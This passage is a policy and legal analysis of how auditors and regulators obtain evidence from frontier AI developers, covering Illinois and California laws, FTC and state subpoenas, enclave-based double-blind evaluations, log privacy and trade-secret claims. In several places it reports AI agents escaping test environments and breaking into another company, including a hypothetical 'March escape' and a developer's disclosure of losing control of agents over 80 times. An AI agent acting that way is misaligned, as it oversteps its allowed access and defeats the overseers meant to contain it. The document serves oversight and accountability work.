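The developer can also require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises, and can limit note-taking and copying. These restrictions are a nuisance when the auditor is reading board minutes, but they could prevent an auditor with formal access to agent transcripts from reviewing them properly. Transcripts can be too long to read without the help of other AI agents, as in the Hugging Face investigation, and the auditor might have only a locked laptop with no search tools.

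Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so an auditor who is refused documents can't sue under it. The Act penalizes a developer that fails to have an audit performed, but doesn't list withholding a document as a separate violation. The attorney general might argue that an audit done without the necessary documents doesn't count as an audit, but no court has yet ruled on this.

The auditor's best protection is therefore the contract. Before accepting the work, the auditor can write in the categories of logs it needs, the model versions it will query, the search tools it will use and the staff it will interview. The auditor also has leverage because the report must carry the lead auditor's signature. The report must also describe the nature of the information reviewed, where the auditor can record that Ostrel refused to hand over the March transcripts.

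### Who receives the report

Besides its findings on compliance and internal controls, the report must explain any material deviation from the law, recommend improvements, describe the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

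The two state bodies can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too, and neither body has an explicit right to the full text. This is strange, because the Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so it evidently expected officials to hold them sometimes. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. An attorney general who wanted to read it would probably have to persuade the company or use an investigative power from another law.

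### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act closely resemble the Illinois law, but the Illinois audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The two earlier laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 53 also requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it doesn't require the developer to involve any.

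*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Evaluators have no right of access, so California has so far done more to support companies' own risk management and disclosure than to verify their claims.

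In September 2026 California tried to improve the supply of auditors through SB 813. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly doesn't oblige developers to hire these auditors, and it gives the auditors no right of access. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards for the assessment of AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has working groups instead.

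Developers may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit, especially if they expect to be sued. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. CIO Dive adds that the registry includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These rules regulate auditors but don't give them access to developers' files. They could also affect audits under the Illinois law, SB 315, because an auditor who travels to a California laboratory to check compliance may first have to register there.

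The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal in Congress, so auditors cannot rely on it. If a federal law passes, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of SB 315, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override state laws without requiring such audits.

| Law | Auditor's right of access | Auditor's independence | Who receives the results | Start |
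|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "All materials reasonably necessary"; depth undefined | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; fees can't depend on the result | The public, the attorney general and the emergency agency, all with redactions | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | None; no audit required | No rule for auditors | No audit report; developers publish their own frameworks and reports | 1 January 2026 |
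| California SB 813 | None; audits are voluntary | No dependence on the developer or control by it; market-rate fees allowed if they don't depend on the result | The state gets the auditor's yearly report on its own methods, not the audit's findings | 1 January 2027; designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None; it regulates auditors | Standards tied to registration | A state registry of auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
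| New York RAISE Act | None; no audit required | No rule for auditors | No audit report; developers publish their own frameworks and reports | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None in force | None in force | None in force | Not yet law |

### How the Federal Trade Commission demands records

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can investigate a company that falsely claims to test dangerous models in sealed environments, but it has no general mandate to inspect the safety of AI. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI.

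The FTC investigates suspected violations mainly through civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to produce records.

1. The commissioners pass a resolution that authorises compulsory demands and describes the subject of the investigation.
2. A commissioner signs the demand. It has to state the suspected conduct and the law that the conduct may violate, describe the records clearly enough for the company to identify them, and set a date for the reply. It can require documents, stored data, written answers or testimony.
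3. The company's lawyers meet the FTC's staff, normally within 14 days. They can agree on a narrower search, a later date or delivery in stages.
4. If they don't agree, the company can petition the commission to limit or cancel the demand. It has 20 days from receiving the demand, or until the reply date if that comes sooner, and it can raise only objections that it has already discussed with the staff. The petition normally becomes public, which may discourage a company that would like to keep the inquiry quiet.
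5. If the commission rejects the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The judge considers whether the inquiry is within the FTC's authority, whether the demand is too vague or burdensome, and whether the records are reasonably relevant.

The relevance test is easy to meet, but the company can delay for months before a judge applies it. The FTC would do well to base its demand for the transcripts of the March escape on a public statement by Ostrel. If Ostrel had told customers that its agents couldn't leave their test environment, the transcripts, the alerts and the internal drafts of that statement would all bear on whether the statement was deceptive. A broader demand for "all records concerning AI safety" would give Ostrel's lawyers a basis for a petition against it.

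The FTC can also study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing, often under oath. The commissioners approve the questions and the list of recipients, and the FTC usually publishes a report on what it learns. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.

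A company can contest a 6(b) order through the same kind of petition, and it can defend a refusal in court. The FTC generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies identical questions.

An industry-wide inquiry could use both tools. With 6(b) orders, the FTC could ask every laboratory how many times its agents had escaped and compare the replies. But the replies would be self-reported, as with the European Commission's first requests for information, so the FTC would also have to demand the underlying logs to check them.

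Neither tool clearly replaces the EU's power to order access to a running model. A demand for stored data could arguably cover a checkpoint, but keeping a copy of the weights in a government office is riskier than using a remote connection, and the copy is less useful without its surrounding software.

### How a state attorney general's subpoena works

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer-protection laws, and most can issue investigative subpoenas, which are orders to hand over records or testify before anyone has filed a lawsuit. The details differ by state. In California, the attorney general can serve one in an investigation within the office's authority without having to prove that the company broke the law.

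As with the FTC, the company can then comply, negotiate the scope, or object and withhold the records. If it refuses, the attorney general can ask a state court to order compliance, and the company can argue there that the subpoena is unauthorised, indefinite or irrelevant to the inquiry. A company that hands over records a little at a time may be harder to deal with than one that refuses outright, because the attorney general has to show the judge what is missing.

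### What California obtained from OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was not the first official to subpoena the company, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. OpenAI said it would provide information about the incident and looked forward to continuing to work with his office, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

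On 16 November, about seven weeks later, Bonta sued. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas had consisted of publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected security incidents in general terms. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

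If this description is accurate, a state with subpoena power had received far less than METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators OpenAI invited in. They had read the agents' message board and raw reasoning without any legal power to demand them. This suggests that a developer's willingness to cooperate can matter more in the first weeks than an official's legal power, though seven weeks is a short time for a contested subpoena.

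In the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state can use this disclosure to ask for the transcripts and alerts behind each case.

OpenAI disputes that it has been obstructive. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

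Bonta's case relies on general laws. The state alleges that OpenAI violated unfair competition law by giving misleading assurances about secure testing, and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while Bonta called it the predictable result of the company's culture. Internal risk assessments and messages from before July would help a court decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but the state apparently didn't have these records when it filed.

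A state can begin a case with allegations it believes to be true and look for proof afterwards. California made its factual allegations "based on information and belief". The Florida Attorney General's Office took a similar approach in a separate complaint against OpenAI, claiming personal knowledge only of the company's public statements.

The lawsuit gives California a stronger way to get information from OpenAI. In discovery, the stage at which each side can obtain evidence from the other, the state can demand documents and data, send OpenAI written questions and question its employees under oath. Under California's ordinary rules, a plaintiff can demand documents ten days after serving the lawsuit, and the defendant normally has 30 days to respond. OpenAI can object, but a judge who already knows the case will rule on the objections. However, discovery covers only what is relevant to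 the claims, and much of what the state learns may stay confidential.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

Illinois's decision to have private auditors inspect frontier developers, rather than a state agency, has some practical advantages. The developer pays, and the auditor can hire specialists whom a state emergency agency would struggle to recruit. Audits happen every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas Bonta's investigation began only after agents had broken into another company. A developer may also speak more freely to an auditor bound by confidentiality than to an official who might sue it.

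Supporters often compare these auditors to accounting firms. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that has advised lawmakers on several of these bills, argues that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron.

Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though its own reputation was at stake. After the scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Accounting is only an analogy, but its lesson is that private audits need a public body to check the auditors. Illinois has no such system, but California's SB 813 moves toward one by requiring the state to develop procedures for suspending an auditor that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents facts.

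Facebook is a closer analogy, since it also had to hire an outside assessor under a legal order, in this case a privacy settlement with the FTC that required an independent assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period ending in early 2017. During that period, Facebook knew that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The public learned the full story from journalists and a whistleblower in 2018. An auditor who checks whether a company's procedures work as described can miss what happens outside them.

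Auditors' dependence on the developer is a further problem. SB 315 bars a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but doesn't define the term. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no fee but relied on free computing credit from OpenAI, and the model that read the transcripts came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. It is unclear whether free credit would count as a financial interest in Illinois. If it did, an auditor could be left with no affordable way to read the logs.

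There may also be too few auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* observed that the 2028 start left roughly a year and a half from when Illinois lawmakers passed the bill to build the necessary expertise. A developer could have trouble finding a qualified firm, and firms might be reluctant to upset one of their few possible clients. Government inspectors wouldn't depend on the developer's fees, but a state would have to compete for the same small group of experts, usually with lower salaries.

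OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring. A serious company may want its rivals to face the same duty, so the endorsement doesn't prove that the law is weak. Still, developers have less to fear from an auditor they choose than from an inspector with a subpoena, especially when they can redact the report before the state reads it. Illinois could remove much of that protection, at little cost, by giving its attorney general the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers.

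## Letting auditors work without leaking weights or user data

Once a developer agrees to give an auditor access, or a law requires it, the two sides have to keep the material from leaking. Nobody can take back leaked weights, and a leak of user conversations would hurt people who took no part in the agreement. The auditor may also need to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that learns them can train its model to answer them.

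### Where the auditor works

For most questions about how a model behaves, the easiest arrangement is an expanded version of the customer API. Ostrel Labs could give an auditor's account access to a version of its model that never refuses, along with the model's raw reasoning, its word probabilities and a way to fine-tune it without seeing the resulting weights. The auditor could work from its own office with its own software and run thousands of tests overnight. This access would be enough to answer the nerve-agent question.

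However, the developer can usually see every question sent through its API, and anyone who steals the auditor's login can use the unrestricted model from anywhere. A thief could also train a copycat model on the answers, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models by sending them automated queries on a large scale.

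An auditor who needs internal code or monitoring records can work on the developer's machines, usually on site, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The developer then controls what leaves those machines. According to a digest by MINT Research, Apollo Research suggests such machines for evaluators who need raw reasoning in bulk, with a limit on how fast data can leave.

A limit like this can protect weights well. Suppose Ostrel's weights fill one terabyte and only one gigabyte a day can leave the machine. A thief would need almost three years to copy the weights, but the auditor could still take out more text each day than a team could read. The limit does little to protect a short secret, such as a training method that can be described in a paragraph.

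A supervised secure room is most useful for protecting secrets short enough to photograph or copy into notes. The room has no outside connection, auditors leave their phones at the door, and the developer's staff check any notes before they leave. Ostrel might use one for its training methods or the details of a weapons test. Auditors can still remember a paragraph, so the duty of confidentiality still matters. The room is also a poor place to run large tests.

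In all three arrangements, the developer controls the machine and can watch the auditor's work. The auditor also has to trust that the machine is running what the developer claims. A hardware-protected enclave can reduce both problems.

### How an enclave works

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the company that runs the computer shouldn't be able to read what is inside. Two parties can each put in something secret and run code that both have approved, and only the agreed result comes out. For example, two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes.

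*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined and 29 co-authors, describes the procedure using OpenMined's software, PySyft. If Fennick Testing tested an Ostrel model this way, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. Ostrel Labs prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. Fennick prepares its test questions and its own code.
2. They start the enclave with an agreed operating system, drivers and copy of PySyft.
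3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation, which is a signed hash of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, so each side can check that the enclave is running what they agreed.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secrets, encrypted on the way in.
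6. Each side reviews the code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whoever the two sides chose in advance.

The attestation is convincing because it is signed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses a private signing key into each of its recent AI chips during manufacture and that no software can read the key. A checking service compares the chip's signed report and one from the main processor with known good values. The enclave receives the key that decrypts the model only after this check passes.

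The review in step 6 is difficult because the code may be secret too. Ostrel wouldn't want to show Fennick how it runs its model so efficiently, and Fennick's grading code could reveal its questions. The report's solution, as MINT Research describes it, is to break each program into pieces too elementary to contain a trade secret. Either side can still hide some passages, but these can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. Fennick can therefore approve code it can't read, because that code can't send Fennick's questions out.

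An attestation shows which software ran, but not whether the test was any good or whether the model in the enclave is the one Ostrel sells. The model's identity needs separate proof. The two sides also have to carefully limit what the program can return, because a program that could return anything could return the weights disguised as answers.

### Hiding the test questions from Google

An outside test of a closed model has usually put one side's secrets at risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the choice from Google DeepMind's side: either the evaluators hand over their questions or the developer hands over its weights. In practice, evaluators have nearly always handed over their questions. Contracts and promises not to log the questions offered some protection, but evaluators had few ways to check that developers honored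 them.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and AVERI tried an enclave instead. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. MLCommons, an industry body that runs the safety test AILuminate, supplied prompts it had never released. The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers. It graded them itself and then gave Google a confidential report.

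Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the method in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing secret was at risk. The 2026 pilot was an advance because both sides contributed material they wanted to protect. But the partners published no safety score for Gemini, so outsiders learned only about the method.

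The protection was also weaker than designed. Rebuilding Gemini's code entirely from open-source parts was too much work, so the enclave ran some Google code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it is a serious gap, because unrestricted code from the developer is the most obvious way for the questions to leak.

Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published code. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. An auditor of Ostrel could reduce this problem by using an unrelated host instead of Ostrel Cloud. It also matters who owns the building, because in 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys that Intel and AMD enclaves use for attestation.

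Most frontier models are too large for one chip. NVIDIA's newer systems can protect up to eight chips working together, and *Double Blind Evals* names encrypted clusters of several machines as the next goal. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that its confidential containers, a related product, don't protect against flaws in the application, attacks that make the system unavailable, or weaknesses in outside networks and storage.

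Extra computing is a small part of the cost. *Double Blind Evals* puts it below 5 per cent, based on NVIDIA's measurements, and NVIDIA claims up to 98 per cent of normal speed for its newer chips. Even if these vendor figures are optimistic, the main expense is the time lawyers and engineers spend on agreements and code review. Once the two sides have done this work, repeating the same test should be much cheaper.

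### Choosing between the four

An enclave is best for a fixed set of secret questions. It is a poor choice for an open-ended investigation, because an auditor who wants to follow up on a strange answer may first need the developer to approve new code.

| Arrangement | Tests possible | Main leak risks | Cost and set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer API | Large sets of queries, automated attacks, fine-tuning; activations only if the developer builds a tool for them | Stolen logins, distillation, test questions visible to the developer | Low if the functions exist already; otherwise the developer has to build them |
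| Developer's machines on site | Potentially anything the developer's own staff can do | Know-how that people carry away; bulk copying if outgoing data is unlimited | Travel, equipment and escorts; METR and Redwood spent six days on one investigation and three weeks on another |
| Supervised secure room | Reading short, highly secret material; small tests | Memory and notes | Supervision for every hour of work |
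| Enclave | Tests that both sides can write as code in advance; the 2026 pilot covered only prompts and answers | Unreviewed code, hardware flaws, results that reveal too much | Under 5 per cent extra computing; legal and code review cost the most |

One audit can use several of these methods. Fennick could put its nerve-agent questions through an enclave, investigate the March escape on Ostrel's machines, and read the training methods in a secure room. A developer that puts the whole audit in the secure room because one document belongs there slows the work without making the other material much safer.

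### Protecting people in the logs

An auditor can test a model without seeing its weights, but usually has to read some logs to find out what happened. Developers can protect the people in those logs by filtering them, replacing names with codes, or keeping the logs in-house and answering the auditor's queries. All three methods can hide the evidence the auditor is looking for.

Filtering means removing records or passages before the auditor sees them. Ostrel would have a good reason to remove passwords from the March transcripts, since some may still work. But if it deleted every password and web address, the auditor couldn't tell where the agent sent the files or whether it had used a password that nobody gave it. Ostrel could replace each password with a label such as "password 3, administrator account", so the auditor could see which password the agent used without learning the password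 itself.

Filters that select whole records are riskier. A keyword search for "escape" would miss an agent that escapes without using the word, and a search limited to March would miss a failed attempt in February. The auditor should get the filter's rules and a count of the records it removed. Someone the developer and the auditor both trust should also read a random sample of those records.

Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes. A developer can compute each code from an email address and a secret key:

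code = H(K, email address)

H is a hash function and K is the key. If the hash used no key, anyone with a list of email addresses could compute the codes and match them to people. As long as Ostrel keeps the same key, each user's code stays the same, so the auditor can follow one person over several months.

If Ostrel used a new key for every file, a leak would do less harm, but twenty innocent chemistry questions from one person might look to the auditor as if they came from twenty people. The same can happen with staff. The engineer who dismissed the March alert may also have approved the May release, and the auditor would miss the connection if the two systems used different codes for her.

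Replacing users' names with codes doesn't hide what they write about themselves. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Chatbot conversations are often more revealing, so auditors should read them on a protected machine even when they are pseudonymised. The same caution applies to the de-identified ChatGPT logs that a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over.

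With remote queries, the developer keeps the logs. The auditor sends a question or a program, and the developer runs it on the full records and returns only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes privacy-preserving audits using OpenMined's tools, including a study of social media recommendation algorithms with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online.

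Remote queries work well for finding out how common something is. They work badly for rare events, because developers protect individuals by withholding small counts or by adding random noise to the answers. Hurel and colleagues include the formal version of adding noise, differential privacy, among their recommended controls. For a count in which each person appears at most once, a standard method is:

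published count = true count + noise

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the published count is off by two on average. That error hardly matters if 40,000 users asked about a poison, but an auditor who wants to know whether any agent escaped can't tell one escape from none. Ostrel should therefore give exact counts for its own agents' incidents, which needn't involve any customer, and add noise only to statistics about users.

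The developer also has to approve or at least run each query, so it learns what the auditor suspects. Encryption might eventually help with this kind of problem. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) tests SealCall, a system that turns an agent's proposed action into numbers and scores its risk while the numbers stay encrypted. The experiment used 1,252 labelled actions from existing public transcripts, so it can't show how well the system would do against a live attack.

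In most investigations, combining the methods works best. The auditor can remotely run a broad search of the complete logs, then read the few dozen matching transcripts in full on Ostrel's machines. Few customers lose any privacy this way, and the auditor still sees the evidence in context.

### Restrictions that protect and restrictions that delay

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access adds to each kind of security risk. They consider the ability to change a model's weights the most dangerous overall, because it lets an attacker remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk. The ratings are only indicative, and many of the incidents that informed them didn't involve outside evaluators. They also didn't rate access to user conversations, so the ratings are more useful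 for protecting a developer's secrets than its customers' privacy.

They recommend giving evaluators only the access their task needs, in an environment that prevents them from exporting sensitive material. Access should expire automatically, and developers should check for old accounts left open. Contracts should require the evaluator to destroy data at the end of the evaluation, require both sides to report breaches, and protect researchers who act in good faith from legal claims.

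Hurel and colleagues want the industry to adopt common terms for levels of access, set shared standards for granting, monitoring and withdrawing access, and exchange information about security incidents. They also say that developers must leave evaluators enough access to do the job. This condition is easy to overlook in a long list of controls, especially one funded by Google.

Before accepting a restriction, an auditor can ask which leak it would prevent and whether a lighter rule would prevent the same leak. Blocking outgoing connections from a machine that holds weights is easy to justify this way, as is an expiry date on a login. Removing search tools from a machine that is already isolated prevents no leak, because the auditor is allowed to read every page anyway. A ban on notes can protect a short secret, but a lighter rule could let the auditor type notes on the developer's machine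 and have someone review them before the auditor takes them away.

Some restrictions protect the model but can also undermine the evaluation. A cap on queries makes distillation harder, but a low cap can make an evaluation worthless, so the developer and the auditor should base the cap on the number of queries the test needs. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns in evaluators' queries to catch theft. That is sensible on an ordinary API, but it would defeat the purpose of a test whose questions are hidden from the developer. For such a test, a limit on how much data evaluators can take out would be a better safeguard.

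### The auditor's own security

Every evaluator with deep access is another target for thieves. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. For each evaluation, it makes a private copy of its analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

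METR's guidance covers leaks that are easy to overlook. A calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and a bet on a prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. If staff confirm that they don't have access to one model, people can work out which one they do have. METR also tells staff to base comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping comparisons between them outside official statements. This protects secrets but makes it harder for the people who know most about developers to speak freely about them.

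METR requires phishing-resistant logins and limits most services to approved devices. It monitors its systems for suspicious activity and escalates any alert left unresolved after 12 hours. It gets ongoing feedback on its security from outside experts and carries out security tests and audits at least once a year. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security standard, but Type I covers how an organisation has designed its controls on a given date, not whether they worked over the following months.

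In the two security incidents METR disclosed in August 2026, attackers stole a key to public models. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious. Strong logins protect people's accounts, but a model's access key usually works for anyone who has it. Ostrel could limit the damage from a stolen key by issuing keys that expire within days and work only from the auditor's own machines.

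Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. That is reasonable, but a developer could use the assessment to keep out a critic, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford a separate one for every developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit outside evaluators. A single accreditation that all developers accepted would cost evaluators less, and no developer could set a stricter standard for evaluators it wanted to keep out.

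## Judging a claim that information is a trade secret

A developer may refuse to put certain documents even in a secure room. Suppose Ostrel Labs' auditor wants to know whether training taught the agent that escaped in March to ignore its limits. The auditor asks for the reward-design documents, which set out what earns an agent points during reinforcement learning and how many. Ostrel Labs replies that the documents are trade secrets and withholds all of them.

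Ostrel may well be right that a rival would be eager to read them, but the auditor, or whoever rules on the claim, also has to ask who would receive the information, whether that recipient needs it, and whether a narrower disclosure would be enough.

### The four questions

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it and can't readily find it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American law is similar. The definition applies to information, so a whole folder isn't a trade secret just because one paragraph in it is.

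Information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret. A record of a failed experiment can qualify, because a rival who read it would know what not to try. An engineer's message warning that the reward scheme encouraged cheating is less likely to qualify. Disclosing it might badly embarrass Ostrel, but it probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

**Who would receive it?** Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection, but showing it to someone with a duty of confidentiality doesn't. This is why Ostrel can share its methods with its own engineers and still call them secret. A strong argument against publishing information may therefore be a weak argument against showing it to an auditor or regulator. The information could still leak, but letting the recipient view it only in a secure room or on Ostrel's own machines can reduce that risk.

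**Does the recipient need it?** The auditor should be able to say which conclusion depends on the document. "We can't tell whether escaping earned the agent a higher score" is a good reason that Ostrel can respond to, while "We want to understand your training" is too vague.

**Would a narrower disclosure be enough?** The auditor might need only one formula, or the scores it produced, rather than the whole folder. But Ostrel shouldn't decide by itself what to include, because it could leave out the page that matters.

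### What the EU's AI Office can receive

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. A developer can rely on it to insist on good security or to oppose publication, but not to refuse a request for information. Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties of model providers, both treat trade secrets as information that authorities may obtain and refer to Article 78 for their protection.

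Under Article 78, the authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. Ostrel would therefore do better to argue that a request for the whole reward folder is too broad than that the folder is secret. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation applies the same limits to the outside experts the Commission appoints, who also have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties.

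The EU Trade Secrets Directive doesn't help a developer refuse a request for information from the AI Office. It protects companies against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets, but it leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose information to the authorities or the public in the public interest. The AI Office's power to request information comes from such a rule.

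The Directive also has exceptions for people who disclose a secret without the company's permission. Under Article 5, a court must reject a company's claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, or protecting another legally recognised interest. Workers can also disclose secrets to their representatives when the representatives need them to do their job. Article 78 of the AI Act makes the same exceptions.

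These exceptions could protect an Ostrel engineer who gave a newspaper proof that the company had lied about the escape. But they are a defence, so she might have to persuade a court that she had acted to serve the public interest. They don't give anyone a right to obtain documents, so an auditor can't use them to get access to the reward folder.

### Who decides whether the claim is good

A developer that claims information is secret usually holds the only copy of the evidence for that claim. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scores.

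A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company that produced the score, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, claimed that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided no further information.

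The woman went back to court. The court-appointed expert thought that she needed the personal data behind her score, the values the company had assigned to her, the ranges within which different data received the same value, and the mathematical formula, which was the alleged trade secret. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, but that list contained those people's data.

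The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming information is a trade secret must give it to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person seeking access may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that a member state can't decide the outcome in advance because EU law requires a decision in each case.

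They also considered what kind of explanation the woman needed. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be clear enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a useful model for narrower disclosure because someone can learn how a scoring system treats a case without learning how the company built it.

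The judgment applies to frontier AI only by analogy, because it concerns a person's right to information about a decision that affected them, and under it the secret goes to a public authority or a court, not to a private auditor. Ostrel's auditor therefore couldn't rely on it to demand the reward folder. But it is a good argument against any arrangement in which the developer makes the final decision on its own secrecy claim.

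### Secrets in the Commission's own files

The Commission may also have to disclose secrets it has collected. If it opens proceedings against a developer and sends its preliminary findings, the developer is entitled to see the evidence. The file could include documents from rivals, cloud hosts and evaluators. Articles 8 and 9 of the Implementing Regulation govern what the developer can read.

Article 9 puts most of the work on whoever claims secrecy. The Commission can set a deadline for the company or person that supplied a document to do the following:

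1. Mark the passages that it considers secret, and say from whom they need to stay secret.
2. Justify the claim for each document or part of a document.
3. Supply a non-confidential version with clear redactions.
4. Describe each redacted piece of information briefly, without giving the secret away.

If the supplier misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, but doesn't have to. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must give the supplier a week to object. It can then override the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

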